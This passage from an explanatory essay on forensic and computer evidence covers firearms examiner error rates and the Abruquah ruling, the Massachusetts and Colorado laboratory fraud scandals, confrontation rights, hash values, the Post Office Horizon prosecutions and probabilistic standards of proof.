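Jurors cannot tell from these rates alone how likely it is that the defendant's gun fired the bullet when an examiner says it did. PCAST's appendix explains how to calculate this. In the new study, examiners identified the gun in 76.6 percent of same-gun bullet comparisons and 0.7 percent of different-gun ones, so an identification was about 109 times as likely when the gun was the right one. If the other evidence puts the probability that police have the right gun at 50 percent, an identification raises it to 109/110, or 99 percent. If the gun is one of 1,000 equally likely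 candidates, an identification raises the probability only to 109/(109 + 999), or about 10 percent. The same testimony can therefore be strong evidence when police found the gun in a suspect's ceiling but weak when they found it by searching a large database.

Inconclusive answers are evidence too. Examiners gave them about three times as often when the guns were different as when they were the same. *Validity of forensic cartridge-case comparisons*, a study of 228 examiners, also found them more common for different guns and concluded that they point towards innocence. A jury that treats "inconclusive" as no evidence is slightly unfair to the defendant.

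All these calculations assume that examiners use "inconclusive" in casework as they do in studies. AFTE's scale has three grades of inconclusive, and the first means that the marks agree somewhat but not enough for an identification. Fader pointed out that if first-grade answers on bullets from different guns counted as false identifications, the error rate would rise from 0.7 to 10.1 percent. An examiner who was cautious in a study but readier to declare an identification in a murder case could make errors that are missing from the study's error rate.

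### The Abruquah decision

The trial judge had barred McVeigh from claiming any level of certainty but had let him identify the Taurus as the source of the bullets. In June 2023 Maryland's Supreme Court ruled four to three that he should not have been allowed to make that identification without qualification, though he could testify that the marks on the crime-scene bullets were consistent with those from the Taurus. The court ordered a new trial.

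The majority was troubled by how often examiners in the new study disagreed with themselves and each other. When examiners re-examined bullets fired from different guns, they chose the same category as before 65 percent of the time. A second examiner chose the same category as the first only 31 percent of the time. Some of this disagreement was about which grade of inconclusive to choose. But even when the researchers merged identifications and eliminations with the inconclusive grades closest to them, two examiners agreed on only 49 percent of these bullets.

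Laboratories usually have a second examiner check every identification, which ought to catch many errors. James Hamby, who testified for the state and had nearly 50 years in the field, said he had never known the second examiner to disagree, and he seemed to regard this as a good sign. The majority took it as evidence that the studies did not reflect casework, since examiners in the study disagreed so often. The second examiner normally knows what the first one decided, and may agree only out of reluctance to contradict a colleague.

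Accuracy also depended heavily on the type of gun. Examiners correctly identified 89.7 percent of same-gun bullet sets from Berettas but only 56.6 percent of those from Rugers. Nobody had comparable figures for Taurus revolvers. The majority found an "analytical gap" between the studies and McVeigh's opinion, the same kind of gap that led the U.S. Supreme Court to uphold the exclusion of experts in *Joiner*.

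Justice Hotten, dissenting, thought the majority should have deferred to the trial judge, who had considered the same evidence and admitted the testimony. Justice Gould criticised Abruquah for not hiring an examiner to check McVeigh's work. The majority replied that nothing in the record showed any examiner was available to the defence in such a case. AFTE objected that the court had minimised the jury's role and had been vague about what counts as "unqualified" testimony.

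Other courts had already imposed similar limits, though these were still the exception in 2023. In 2018 a federal judge had restricted McVeigh himself to saying that marks were "consistent". Maryland's courts have since had to work out what the ruling permits. In 2025 an appeals court there allowed an examiner to testify that a single unknown gun "could not be excluded" as the source of evidence from two crime scenes (Mealey's, *Maryland Firearms Examiner's Testimony Is Admissible Under Abruquah, Court Says*, 2025).

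The ruling makes examiners' claims more modest, but it does not require anyone to tell the jury how often examiners are wrong. The hair cases suggest that modest claims may not be enough, because juries convicted innocent people after hearing only that hairs were "similar". PCAST's proposal would be more useful to jurors, who would hear that examiners in a suitable study had wrongly identified a gun in 1 of every 66 definite answers, and that the true rate could be as high as 1 in 46.

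### Tests that look like casework

The examiners in these studies all knew they were being studied, and people often behave differently when they know someone is watching (the Hawthorne effect). An examiner might take more care than usual, or choose "inconclusive" on a hard comparison because a wrong answer counts as an error and an inconclusive one does not. In casework, police have often already identified a suspect, and an examiner who knows this may expect a match. The participants were also volunteers, and better examiners may be more likely to volunteer.

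Some differences work the other way. Participants in the new study did not have a colleague check their answers, and many said that not having the gun made them more cautious about eliminating it. Monson and colleagues think real evidence is generally easier than their samples, so their error rates may be an upper limit for casework. Fader's opinion instead assumes that crime-scene evidence is less pristine. Both may be right about different cases, since a crime-scene bullet can come from a gun that marks clearly and still be badly damaged.

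The proficiency tests that laboratories routinely give their examiners are weak evidence of how often examiners make mistakes, because examiners know they are being tested and the tests tend to be easy. The president of the leading American testing company said in 2015 that "easy tests are favored by the community". McVeigh did not know of anyone in his laboratory who had ever failed one.

A blind proficiency test avoids the first problem by disguising the test as an ordinary case. PCAST compared this to how the Transportation Security Administration tests airport screeners by sending weapons through checkpoints in luggage. It hoped large forensic laboratories would widely use blind tests within five years. The Houston Forensic Science Center, which is independent of the police, had begun using them for firearms in December 2015.

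Neuman, Hundl and colleagues (2022), in *Blind testing in firearms*, describe how the laboratory runs its blind tests. Staff in a separate quality division fire guns that the police plan to destroy, guns from the laboratory's reference collection, or guns of their own. They mark the bullets and cartridge cases with ultraviolet ink, which examiners cannot see, so that the quality division can later tell which gun fired each item. They then package the items to look like a normal police submission. Since mid-2018 the laboratory has aimed to send its examiners about one such case a month.

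Between 2015 and 2021, examiners completed 51 of these cases with no false identifications or false eliminations. They called 74 percent of different-gun comparisons and 31 percent of same-gun comparisons inconclusive. If the disguise worked, Houston's examiners did not know they were being tested, yet they chose "inconclusive" at least as often as the examiners in the FBI and Ames study. That would count against the worry that examiners choose it mainly because they know about the test. Maryland's lawyers cited the Houston results in Abruquah's appeal, but the judges declined to consider them because the trial court had not seen them.

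The Houston results come from one laboratory, which designed and graded its own tests and counted inconclusive answers as acceptable. Two examiners had to agree on each answer, so the results measure the laboratory's whole process rather than individual examiners' skill. The perfect score rests on little data, because only 37 of the 143 different-gun comparisons produced a definite answer. By PCAST's method, zero errors in 37 gives an upper bound of about 8 percent, or 1 in 13, on the false-identification rate. If the true rate were 1 in 66, as in the first Ames study, a laboratory with 37 definite answers would more likely than not see no false identifications. Laboratories would have to pool their blind tests to learn whether examiners do better or worse in casework than in studies.

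## The Massachusetts drug laboratories and chain of custody

Error rates count the mistakes of examiners who do the work. They don't cover a chemist who skips the test or tests powder other than what the police seized. Chain of custody helps ensure that the right powder is tested, but it does very little about skipped tests. This became clear at Massachusetts's State Laboratory Institute in Boston, which had certified the powder in *Melendez-Diaz*.

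### From the street to the courtroom

A witness can recognise a gun by its serial number, but one bag of white powder looks much like another, so the court depends on a record of everyone who held it. The Massachusetts Office of the Inspector General's *Investigation of the Drug Laboratory at the William A. Hinton State Laboratory* (2014) describes the steps at the Boston laboratory, usually called the Hinton lab. With typical police procedure added at each end, the chain has six links:

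1. The officer who seizes the bag seals it, labels it with the date and place, and signs across the seal. Someone must be able to testify that this bag came from the defendant.
2. The police log the bag into storage and later take it to the laboratory, where an evidence officer gives it a control number and puts it in a safe. The seal should still be intact.
3. A chemist collects the bag. The evidence officer scans its barcode into a database, and both of them initial a paper logbook.
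4. The chemist brings the bag back after testing, and an evidence officer scans it into the safe again.
5. A police officer collects the bag and signs a sheet listing the sample numbers, which the evidence officer also signs.
6. The police store the bag until the trial, where a witness identifies the label and seal and the judge admits the bag as an exhibit.

The testing happens between the third and fourth links. One chemist weighs the powder, does preliminary tests and prepares a small vial. A second chemist is supposed to confirm the result by running the sample through a gas chromatography/mass spectrometry instrument. Both then sign a certificate in front of a notary.

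### How sure the court must be

A party offering an item as evidence must authenticate it, which means showing that the item is what the party says it is. The standard is low. Under Rule 901 of the Federal Rules of Evidence, a bag of drugs meets it if a reasonable jury could find that the bag is the one the police seized, even if the judge is not convinced. Courts usually want a fuller record for powder than for an object with a serial number, but they tend to require only a reasonable probability that nobody swapped or altered the powder. They also presume that officials handled it properly unless something suggests otherwise. To convict, the jury must still be sure beyond a reasonable doubt that the defendant had cocaine, but it does not have to be that sure of each link in the chain of custody.

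Gaps in the chain of custody usually affect the weight of evidence rather than its admissibility because most of them have innocent explanations. A judge who excluded evidence over every missing signature would end many prosecutions in which nobody seriously doubts what the powder is. Jurors can also understand a missing signature much more easily than mass spectrometry.

The Hinton lab's records give this rule some support. Investigators found 1,144 samples from 2006 to 2012 that had a complete database record but were missing initials in the logbook. Sometimes a chemist had skipped the first or last line of a long list. All 1,144 had gone to a chemist and then back to the police. Another 196 samples had no record of reaching a chemist, and at least 159 of those had gone to Annie Dookhan.

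Even a complete chain of custody is weaker evidence than it seems. Suppose each of the six links passes on the right bag 99 percent of the time. If the links fail independently, the chance that all six held is 0.99⁶, or about 94 percent. The result depends little on independence. Six links that each fail 1 percent of the time can affect at most 6 percent of bags, so the figure can't fall below 94 percent. It rises towards 99 percent if the failures tend to affect the same bags.

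That 94 percent is the chance that the exhibit is the bag the police seized. It does not depend on which tests, if any, the chemist ran.

### Annie Dookhan

Dookhan started at the Hinton lab in 2003, after its analysts had tested Melendez-Diaz's powder. In August 2012 she admitted to state police detectives that she had identified many samples by looking at them. She grouped samples that looked alike, tested a few and reported all of them as tested, a practice chemists call dry-labbing. If later testing showed that a sample was not what she had reported, she contaminated it to match, according to the Equal Justice Initiative's *Over 20,000 Drug Cases Dismissed Due to Lab Chemist Fraud*. She also forged colleagues' initials and made up data showing that an instrument was working correctly. In 2013 she pleaded guilty to 27 counts and went to prison for three years.

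Dookhan's certificates looked like everyone else's, with the signatures of two chemists and a notary. But the second chemist normally tested a vial that Dookhan had prepared. If she put cocaine from another bag into that vial, an honest colleague with a working instrument would confirm a false result.

Her colleagues noticed that something was wrong. In 2004 she analysed 8,391 samples, while the next most productive chemist of that period averaged 3,640 a year. In January 2010 two supervisors, Charles Salemi and Elisabeth O'Brien, audited a month of her paperwork but did not look at the underlying test data. One of the samples they audited had shown no cocaine in two runs of the instrument and then a very strong signal in a third.

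Another chemist, Michael Lawler, began secretly checking her discarded microscope slides to see whether she was running the test for cocaine. When he took his suspicions to the chemists' union, an official warned him about defaming a colleague, and he said no more about them. Daniel Renczkowski saw dozens of open, unnumbered vials lined up on her bench and noticed that the confirmatory instrument's results differed from her preliminary ones more often than usual. He and Kate Corbett each reported that she had forged their initials. Salemi's explanation was that she was rushing.

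Missing entries in the custody records eventually exposed Dookhan, but only after staff had filled in such entries several times. The database filled in a chemist's name automatically if an evidence officer had scanned the sample out. When the name was missing, O'Brien would call it a computer glitch, and the evidence officers typed the name in by hand. On June 16, 2011, evidence officer Shirley Sprague had to do this for about five samples in a row and reported it. O'Brien checked the logbook and the safe and found that Dookhan had taken 90 samples without signing for them. A few days later, someone had filled in the blank lines in the logbook with the initials of an evidence officer who had not been at work.

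Managers let Dookhan finish testing the samples she had, including those 90, and told nobody outside the building for more than five months. The state police took over the laboratory in the summer of 2012, and the governor closed it that August after she confessed. The New England Innocence Project's *Annie Dookhan is Not the Point* (2014) blames the lack of any check independent of management. That seems right, since at least four colleagues had raised concerns and the same few managers had handled all of those concerns.

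### Sonja Farak

Sonja Farak worked at the state's drug laboratory in Amherst from 2004 until 2013 and used drugs for most of that time. She first took the laboratory's reference standards, which are drugs of known identity that chemists compare samples with. Later she took drugs from police samples, including some assigned to another chemist, and she tested evidence while high. A colleague exposed her in January 2013 after noticing that two samples were missing. Farak pleaded guilty in 2014 and was sentenced to 18 months in jail.

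Custody records could not reveal most of Farak's tampering, because she was allowed to have the samples logged to her. She also tampered with samples she took from her colleague, and the log for those could have no gaps and still omit her name.

State prosecutors at first said her misconduct had lasted about six months. They had therapy worksheets from her car that pointed to drug use in 2011, but did not give them to defence lawyers. In 2017 a judge found that two former assistant attorneys general had committed a fraud on the court.

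Farak had also worked at the Hinton lab before moving to Amherst. The Massachusetts Office of the Inspector General concluded in 2014 that Dookhan was the "sole bad actor" at Hinton. Wood & Nathanson, a defence firm, disputes this in *Emails reveal new evidence of misconduct at Hinton Drug Laboratory*, arguing that the office's internal emails show wider problems. The office has since published an account of how its investigation covered Farak and the other chemists.

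### The dismissals

The first people to seek a remedy for everyone affected by Dookhan included three defendants who had pleaded guilty after she signed their certificates, according to Justia's *Bridgeman v. Dist. Attorney for Suffolk Dist* (2015). Massachusetts's highest court, the Supreme Judicial Court, declined to throw out all the convictions at once, but ruled that defendants who challenged their pleas could not receive a harsher punishment.

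Reviewing the cases one at a time proved unworkable, as prosecutors eventually listed more than 20,000 people who might have been affected. In January 2017 the court instead required prosecutors to sort their lists and identify the convictions they would give up (Gants, 2017, *Bridgeman SJC Decision*). This shifted most of the work from defendants to prosecutors, who now had to act to save a conviction.

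The district attorneys gave up nearly all of the cases. The Massachusetts Supreme Judicial Court's *Supreme Judicial Court Dismisses Over 21,000 Cases Affected by the Breach* (2017) puts the number at 21,587, across seven district attorneys' offices. The order, Gaziano's *Declaratory Judgment* (2017), dismissed the charges "with prejudice", which means prosecutors cannot bring them again. In 2018 the court also threw out the drug convictions that rested on Farak's certificates and those based on samples anyone at the Amherst laboratory had tested since the start of 2009. The Farak dismissals came to more than 16,000 cases.

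Nobody knows how many of these people had something other than an illegal drug. Many probably did have drugs, and some had admitted it. The courts dismissed the cases because they could no longer tell which test results were real.

Honest testing could also produce a wrongful conviction. In a follow-up report, the Massachusetts Office of the Inspector General found that the laboratory had listed two substances, BZP and "Foxy", as controlled drugs when neither was illegal in Massachusetts.

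### The right to question the analyst

The Sixth Amendment gives criminal defendants the right to confront the witnesses against them. In *Crawford v. Washington* (2004), the Supreme Court held that prosecutors generally cannot use an absent witness's "testimonial" statements, roughly those made with a prosecution in mind, unless the witness is unavailable and the defendant had an earlier chance to cross-examine. Massachusetts argued in *Melendez-Diaz* that chemists who report neutral scientific results are not this kind of witness. Justice Antonin Scalia, writing for the majority, rejected the argument because the certificates were sworn statements prepared for use at trial. He thought the prospect of questioning would deter fraud, and that an analyst who had faked a result might reconsider before repeating it under oath.

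In dissent, Justice Anthony Kennedy questioned who "the analyst" was, since one person may prepare the sample, another may read the graph, a third may calibrate the machine, and a fourth may certify that everyone followed procedure. He also doubted that questioning would achieve much, because a chemist who runs thousands of tests will not remember any particular one. And he expected the rule to be a heavy burden. Philadelphia had prosecuted 25,000 drug crimes in 2007 and had 18 drug analysts. If 5 percent of such cases went to trial, each analyst would have to testify about 69 times a year. The majority replied that some states already followed the rule without serious trouble, and that few defendants would insist on having the analyst testify.

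Kennedy was partly right about the burden. The output of every chemist at the Hinton lab fell sharply after the decision. Dookhan's recorded court appearances took 91.7 hours in the rest of 2009 and 201.5 hours, or about five working weeks, in 2010.

Testifying in court did not expose Dookhan's fraud, and it evidently did not deter her. If a lawyer had asked whether she had run the tests, she would have said yes, and the paperwork would have supported her answer. Questioning could have caught a simpler lie. She falsely testified that she held a master's degree in chemistry, which a lawyer could have checked by calling the university. The laboratory also did not disclose additional test results that were inconsistent with the ones it reported, so lawyers could not use them in questioning. Because of these undisclosed results, the inspector general's office set out to retest about 2,000 samples.

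The ruling did help indirectly. All the chemists were spending more time in court, so their output should have stayed down. But Dookhan's recovered within months and was soon almost twice that of the next most productive chemist, which led O'Brien to raise the alarm in December 2009.

### Substitute analysts and *Smith v. Arizona*

Prosecutors looked for ways to avoid calling the chemist who had done the test. In *Bullcoming v. New Mexico* (2011), they called a colleague to present a blood-alcohol report because the laboratory had put the original analyst on unpaid leave without giving a reason. The Supreme Court held that the colleague was not an adequate substitute, since the defense could not ask the colleague what the analyst had done or why the analyst was on leave.

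Another approach was to have a substitute give an independent opinion based on the absent analyst's notes. Many courts allowed this on the theory that the notes were offered only to explain the opinion, not as true. In *Smith v. Arizona* (2024), analyst Elizabeth Rast had tested suspected drugs and then left the laboratory. Greggory Longoni, who took no part in the tests, used her records to tell the jury that the items were methamphetamine and cannabis products.

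All nine justices agreed that the Arizona court's reasoning was wrong. Justice Elena Kagan explained that Longoni's opinion had value only if what Rast had written was true, so the jury was in effect relying on Rast. This would matter a great deal with an analyst like Dookhan, because a careful, honest colleague reading her file would have found the records of a proper test, and cross-examining him would have revealed nothing more.

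The Court did not decide whether Rast's notes were testimonial. It sent that question back to Arizona's courts, where the answer would depend on her main purpose in writing them. An analyst may write notes for a trial, but also to satisfy accreditation rules or to remind herself what she did. If courts treat notes as internal records, substitute analysts may still be able to rely on them. The underlying law may change too. When the Court declined to hear *Franklin v. New York* in March 2025, Justice Samuel Alito suggested reconsidering *Crawford*, and Justice Neil Gorsuch questioned the purpose test.

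### Yvonne Woods

Colorado has had a similar scandal with DNA, the strongest method in forensic science. Bradbury's *Inside the investigation of a Colorado Bureau of Investigation scientist's years of misconduct* reports that Yvonne "Missy" Woods worked for the bureau for 29 years and handled two to three times as many cases as other analysts. In some sexual assault cases, she deleted data showing that swabs contained male DNA, which let her close the case without looking for a man's profile, according to Forensic Magazine's *Concerns Over CBI's Response to DNA Scandal as Murder Cases Impacted*. Such a deletion could protect a rapist or hide evidence that the police had the wrong man.

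An intern found the problem in September 2023 while entering old results for a research project. The instrument that measures DNA in a sample copies it repeatedly and calculates the original quantity from the number of cycles needed to reach a set level. The intern noticed a 2018 sample that had a cycle number for male DNA but no quantity. *Report of Investigation* (Hassenstab, 2024) states that the manufacturer confirmed the instrument cannot produce one without the other. By January 2024 the bureau had linked anomalies in Woods's work to 652 cases. It later acknowledged problems in nearly one in ten of her more than 10,780 cases, according to *Colorado justices say access to Missy Woods data must be litigated* (Colorado Politics, 2025).

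As in Massachusetts, the laboratory had received warnings. A co-worker questioned her testing in 2014. In 2018 a reviewer compared her worksheet with data taken directly from the instrument and found that she had deleted values. Managers took her off casework, but she was back by November. In 2021 a quality manager closed the matter after a supervisor said it had not happened again. The intern's case was also from 2018, and nobody seems to have searched her other worksheets for the same pattern until 2023.

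Woods pleaded guilty in June 2026 to cybercrime, perjury, forgery and attempting to influence a public servant. On September 8 a judge sentenced her to ten years in prison, according to the Associated Press' *Former Colorado crime analyst gets 10-year prison sentence for manipulating DNA data* (2026). Michael Clark left prison in 2025 after a judge vacated his murder conviction, though prosecutors said they would try him again. In two other homicide cases, prosecutors accepted lighter plea deals because they feared that her involvement would lead to acquittals.

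The director of the Colorado Bureau of Investigation has admitted that it missed the signs for years (Vaccarelli, 2026, *Colorado Bureau of Investigation director says department missed signs*). In November 2026 the American Civil Liberties Union and the Exoneration Project alleged a cover-up and asked the Colorado Supreme Court to step in. The court will hear arguments on January 13, 2027, about a judge's dismissal of a child sexual assault case because Woods had first analysed the DNA. The Denver Focal's *Colorado Supreme Court to weigh Weld County DNA dismissal* (2026) suggests that the ruling could affect thousands of other cases.

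### Hash values

Woods altered spreadsheets, which a hash function can protect much better than a logbook can. A hash function turns a file of any size into a short string of characters, called its hash value. The same file always gives the same value, and even a tiny change gives a completely different one. With SHA-256, a widely used hash function, the value for "hello" begins 2cf24dba and the value for "Hello" begins 185f8db3. SHA-256 has 2²⁵⁶ possible values, a number with 78 digits, and nobody knows a practical way to make a different file with the same value.

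An investigator who seizes a laptop can copy its drive and record the hash values of the original and the copy. Anyone can repeat the calculation years later. If the values match, the copy is identical to the original, no matter how many people have held it. Since December 2017, Rule 902(14) of the Federal Rules of Evidence has let a qualified person certify such a match in writing, so nobody has to testify about it unless the other side has a real challenge. Drug samples have no hash values, so courts still need to know who held them.

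The hash value must be stored where anyone who might alter the file cannot reach it, or that person could change both. A match shows only that the file has not changed since the value was first calculated, so a recording faked before then would still pass. If a worksheet lists a bag's weight as 1.9 grams, the hash value can show that nobody has edited the number, but not that the scale read 1.9.

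If Woods's laboratory had stored a hash value for each spreadsheet as it came off the instrument, a routine check would have revealed her deletions. The same check would not have exposed Dookhan's certificates, because they were already false when she signed them.

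## The Post Office Horizon prosecutions and the burden of proof

A matching hash value cannot show whether the program that wrote a file was working properly. English criminal courts presume it was unless someone produces evidence of a fault. That evidence can be very hard to get, as hundreds of people who ran British post offices found when the Post Office accused them of stealing.

Subpostmasters are mostly self-employed and run branches for the Post Office, often inside a shop. In 1999 the Post Office began installing Horizon, an accounting system from the technology company Fujitsu, across its network. The law firm Mayer Brown (2025) reports that between then and 2015, courts convicted more than 900 subpostmasters of theft, fraud and false accounting on Horizon evidence. The previous 11 years had 90 convictions, most of them after Horizon first came into use in 1996. The Post Office brought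 about 700 of the later prosecutions itself, so in those cases it was the alleged victim, the investigator and the prosecutor.

Convictions had risen from about eight a year to more than 50. The rise was a good reason to check the software, though it did not prove a fault, since a better accounting system might also catch more thieves.

### How a false shortfall arose

Horizon recorded each sale, deposit and payment, and calculated how much cash the branch should have. The subpostmaster then counted the cash. In a hypothetical example, a branch starts the day with £10,000, takes in £6,000 and pays out £9,000, so it should have £7,000 left. If Horizon fails to record a £1,000 pension payment, its calculated balance will be £8,000. The branch will appear to be £1,000 short, although no money is missing.

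A fault in Horizon came to light at Dalmellington in Scotland in 2015. A subpostmaster was recording a delivery of £8,000 in cash when the screen seemed to stick, so she pressed the key again. Horizon recorded the delivery four times, which created a false shortfall of £24,000. Fujitsu found that the same fault had occurred 112 times in five years. Fujitsu staff could also change a branch's accounts remotely without the subpostmaster's knowledge, which the Post Office denied for years.

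The Post Office told subpostmasters to repay shortfalls out of their own money. From 2005, they could not start a new accounting period without accepting Horizon's figure. A subpostmaster who could not pay might sign a declaration of cash that was not there, hoping the error would correct itself, but this was false accounting. Jo Hamilton, who ran a village branch in Hampshire, pleaded guilty to false accounting after the Post Office agreed to drop a theft charge. The Post Office also required her not to blame Horizon in court. When a subpostmaster pleaded guilty, no jury considered whether the money had ever been missing.

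### Seema Misra's trial

Seema Misra took over a Post Office branch in West Byfleet, Surrey, in 2005. Her accounts soon showed shortfalls, and she at first suspected her staff. When auditors came in January 2008, the branch appeared to be about £74,000 short. She admitted false accounting but denied theft, and a jury tried her on the theft charge at Guildford in October 2010.

Misra's expert, the computer scientist Charles McLachlan, had to explain how Horizon might have produced the shortfall. The defence asked to see a part of the system where errors could reportedly be reproduced, how staff at the Post Office's accounting centre corrected branch transactions, and the known error log, in which Fujitsu listed Horizon's faults and how to deal with them. McLachlan got none of this. He received transaction data for about 13 months of the two and a half years she had run the branch. Her lawyers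 asked the court to stop the case because the Post Office had not disclosed enough, but the court refused.

McLachlan could therefore suggest possible faults but could not show that any of them had occurred at West Byfleet. Gareth Jenkins, a Fujitsu engineer who had worked on Horizon for years, testified for the prosecution and rejected each suggestion. The judge reminded the jurors that there was no direct evidence that Misra had taken any money, and no sign that she had saved or spent it. He asked whether they accepted the prosecution's case that Horizon was a proven and reliable system. They convicted her, and he sentenced her to 15 months in prison on her son's tenth birthday, when she was eight weeks pregnant. She collapsed when she heard the sentence, as Lord Arbuthnot, a Conservative peer who campaigned for the subpostmasters, recalled in a debate reproduced in Westminster Brief's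 *Victims and Courts Bill* (2026).

Days before the trial, the Post Office's criminal lawyers received a note by Jenkins about a bug that had hidden discrepancies in the accounts of about 60 branches, but they did not give it to the defence. The bug was in a newer version of Horizon, so it could not have caused Misra's shortfall. But her lawyers could have used the note to ask how many other faults there were and how long Fujitsu had taken to notice them.

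### Section 69 and the presumption

Until 2000, a prosecutor who relied on a computer record had to show that the computer was working. Section 69 of the Police and Criminal Evidence Act 1984, reproduced in the Ministry of Justice's *Use of evidence generated by software in criminal proceedings* (2025), made a computer-produced document inadmissible as evidence of the facts in it unless someone proved two things:

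- there were no reasonable grounds for thinking it inaccurate because of improper use of the computer;
- the computer was operating properly at all relevant times, or any fault had not affected the document's accuracy.

The Law Commission, which advises the government on law reform, recommended repealing section 69 in 1997. It thought that most computer errors were either easy to spot or came from mistakes in the data people typed in. Prosecutors also found the section awkward. In one drink-driving case, the defence argued as far as the House of Lords that a breath-testing machine's result was inadmissible because its clock was more than an hour wrong, and lost. The Post Office, the Crown Prosecution Service, the tax authority and the telephone company BT had all asked for the section to be repealed.

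After the repeal, courts fell back on an older common-law presumption that mechanical instruments, such as traffic lights, were working. A presumption is a fact that a court takes as true until the other party produces evidence against it. Formally, the prosecution still had to prove guilt by making the jury sure that Misra had stolen the money. But the defence had to produce some evidence that Horizon might have been faulty before the prosecution had to prove that it was not.

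Stephen Mason, a barrister who has long criticised the presumption that computers work correctly, argues in *The use of evidence generated by software in criminal proceedings* (2025) that casting some doubt on the system should be enough to rebut it. In practice, he writes, defendants struggle to pay for experts, and their lawyers often don't know what to ask for. The Law Commission's reasoning that most computer errors are either obvious or caused by incorrect input also fails for a system like Horizon. If a pension payment goes missing, the total still looks ordinary, and the subpostmaster may have typed everything correctly.

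People disagree about how much the presumption that computers are reliable contributed to the convictions. The journalist Nick Wallis writes in Post Office Scandal's *Proposed amendment to legal presumption about the reliability of computers* that, to his knowledge, nobody quoted it in a subpostmaster's case. Mason replies that the prosecutor in Misra's trial did use it. Lawyers and judges may also rely on the presumption without naming it, by asking the defendant what was wrong with the computer and treating the lack of an answer as evidence that it worked.

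In a civil case, the Post Office sued Lee Castleton, a subpostmaster in Bridlington, for a shortfall of about £26,000. He could not afford a lawyer. In 2007 the judge held that Castleton had the whole burden of proving the accounts wrong because he had signed them, and found no evidence of a fault in Horizon. Castleton had to pay the Post Office's costs of £321,000, which bankrupted him.

### Evidence in the accuser's hands

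Disclosure should have made up for this. English law requires a prosecutor to give the defence any material that might reasonably undermine the prosecution's case or help the accused. Fujitsu had a secure audit record of what each branch had typed, the known error log, and thousands of reports of individual problems. The Post Office could ask Fujitsu for these records, but its contract limited the number of audit requests it could make each year without paying extra.

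Judges are wary of "fishing expeditions", in which a party demands documents in the hope of finding something useful, so they want a request for records to identify what is wrong. But a subpostmaster saw only the final figure and needed the records to find out what was wrong. According to the Institute of Advanced Legal Studies' *Recommendations for the probity of computer evidence* (2020), judges often refuse to order disclosure in disputes over computer evidence. Mason thinks they confuse the two rules by presuming that the computer worked and then seeing little reason to order disclosure of records that might show it did not.

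The Post Office also failed to disclose what its own lawyers had found. In July 2013 Simon Clarke, a barrister advising it, concluded that Jenkins had known of bugs, left them out of his statements and breached an expert's duty to the court. Jenkins later told a public inquiry that he had not understood that duty. A few weeks after his first advice, Clarke reported that someone had ordered the minutes of meetings about Horizon's faults to be shredded. Misra and other convicted subpostmasters did not learn of the first advice until November 2020.

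Courts have a partial remedy for missing evidence, called an adverse inference. If a party could have produced evidence and did not, the fact-finder may infer that the evidence would have hurt that party's case. In *Armory v. Delamirie* (1722), a chimney sweep's boy found a jewel and took it to a goldsmith, whose apprentice removed the stones and refused to return them. Nobody could say what the stones were worth, so the judge told the jury to assume they were of the finest quality unless the goldsmith produced them.

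The inference is only as strong as the party's reasons for producing the evidence. If the stone had been poor, the goldsmith could have saved money by showing it to the jury. A company may withhold a log because it contains something damaging, or because retrieving it is expensive and nobody has insisted. In American federal civil cases, a judge may tell jurors to assume that lost electronic records were unfavourable only after finding that the party meant to deprive its opponent of them. An English criminal court can exclude evidence or stop an unfair prosecution, but a judge who accepts that the missing records are probably irrelevant will do neither. The defence must also know that the records exist before it can object to their absence.

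### The 2019 judgment

About 550 subpostmasters, led by Alan Bates, sued the Post Office together. A commercial funder paid for the case in return for a share of any money they won. At first, the Post Office questioned whether the known error log existed and argued that it was irrelevant. The claimants eventually got the log, along with more than 200,000 records of reported problems, and each side's expert spent months examining them.

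In December 2019, in *Bates v. Post Office*, Justice Peter Fraser ruled that bugs in Horizon could cause false shortfalls and had done so many times. He found that the version in use until 2010 was "not remotely robust", and that Fujitsu could alter branch accounts without the subpostmaster knowing. The claimants could prove that Horizon was faulty when Misra could not, mainly because they had the records and could pay an expert to read them. They settled for £57.75 million, most of which went on legal and funding costs. The Post Office spent more than £100 million of public money on its defence, according to Lord Beamish, another campaigning peer, in Parallel Parliament's *Victims and Courts Bill Debate* (2026).

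In April 2021 the Court of Appeal quashed 39 convictions, including Misra's. The court held that the Post Office had treated a figure from an unreliable system as a real loss and expected defendants to prove that no money was missing. This, it said, "effectively sought to reverse the burden of proof". An Act of Parliament quashed most of the remaining convictions in England, Wales and Northern Ireland on May 24, 2024. Like the Massachusetts courts that dismissed the drug cases, Parliament did this without deciding who had been guilty.

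### How sure a court should be

A court can make two kinds of mistake about a claim. It can accept a false one or reject a true one, and the standard of proof decides how it trades one mistake against the other. The American law professor John Kaplan set out the reasoning in 1968, using decision theory. Let p be the probability that the claim is true, Cfp the cost of accepting it if it is false (a false positive), and Cfn the cost of rejecting it if it is true (a false negative). Accepting the claim has an expected cost of (1 − p) × Cfp, and rejecting it has an expected cost of p × Cfn. Accepting is therefore the better choice only when

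p > Cfp / (Cfp + Cfn)

The English jurist William Blackstone wrote in the 1760s that it is better for ten guilty people to escape than for one innocent person to suffer. If convicting an innocent person is ten times as bad as acquitting a guilty one, the threshold for conviction is 10/(10 + 1), or about 91 percent. In most civil cases, wrongly making a defendant pay seems about as bad as wrongly leaving a claimant unpaid. The threshold is then 1/(1 + 1), or 50 percent, which matches the civil standard of "more likely than not".

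The number of guilty people who go free for each innocent person convicted also depends on whom prosecutors charge and how good the evidence is, so the formula does not guarantee a ratio of ten to one. It also assumes that correct verdicts do no harm. English judges do not give juries a percentage for the standard of proof.

Some philosophers and lawyers deny that proof is a probability. L. Jonathan Cohen gave an example in 1977. A thousand people are watching a rodeo, but only 499 paid. If the organiser sues one spectator picked at random, the probability that this person did not pay is 50.1 percent, which is above the civil threshold. Yet most people think the organiser should lose, because the same evidence would win a case against every spectator, including the 499 who paid. In a criminal version, 99 of 100 prisoners join in killing a guard, and nobody can tell which one did not. The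 probability of guilt is 99 percent for each prisoner, but few people would convict any of them on that basis.

One reply is that such cases have too little evidence. The organiser could have issued tickets or called a gatekeeper to testify, and a probability of 50.1 percent might change completely if he had. So it can matter how complete the evidence is, as well as which side it favours. This reply works less well for the prisoners, where no better evidence may exist. Many philosophers think a verdict needs evidence connected to what the particular defendant did.

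Another objection applies to claims with several parts. Suppose a claimant must prove that a driver was careless and that the carelessness caused an injury. If each has a probability of 70 percent and they are independent, the probability of both is only 49 percent. Judges usually tell juries to consider whether each element meets the standard, so the claimant would win even though the claim is probably false. Laurence Tribe warned in 1971 that jurors may give too much weight to evidence that has a number attached, as Santae Tribble's jury may have done with the "one chance in 10 million".

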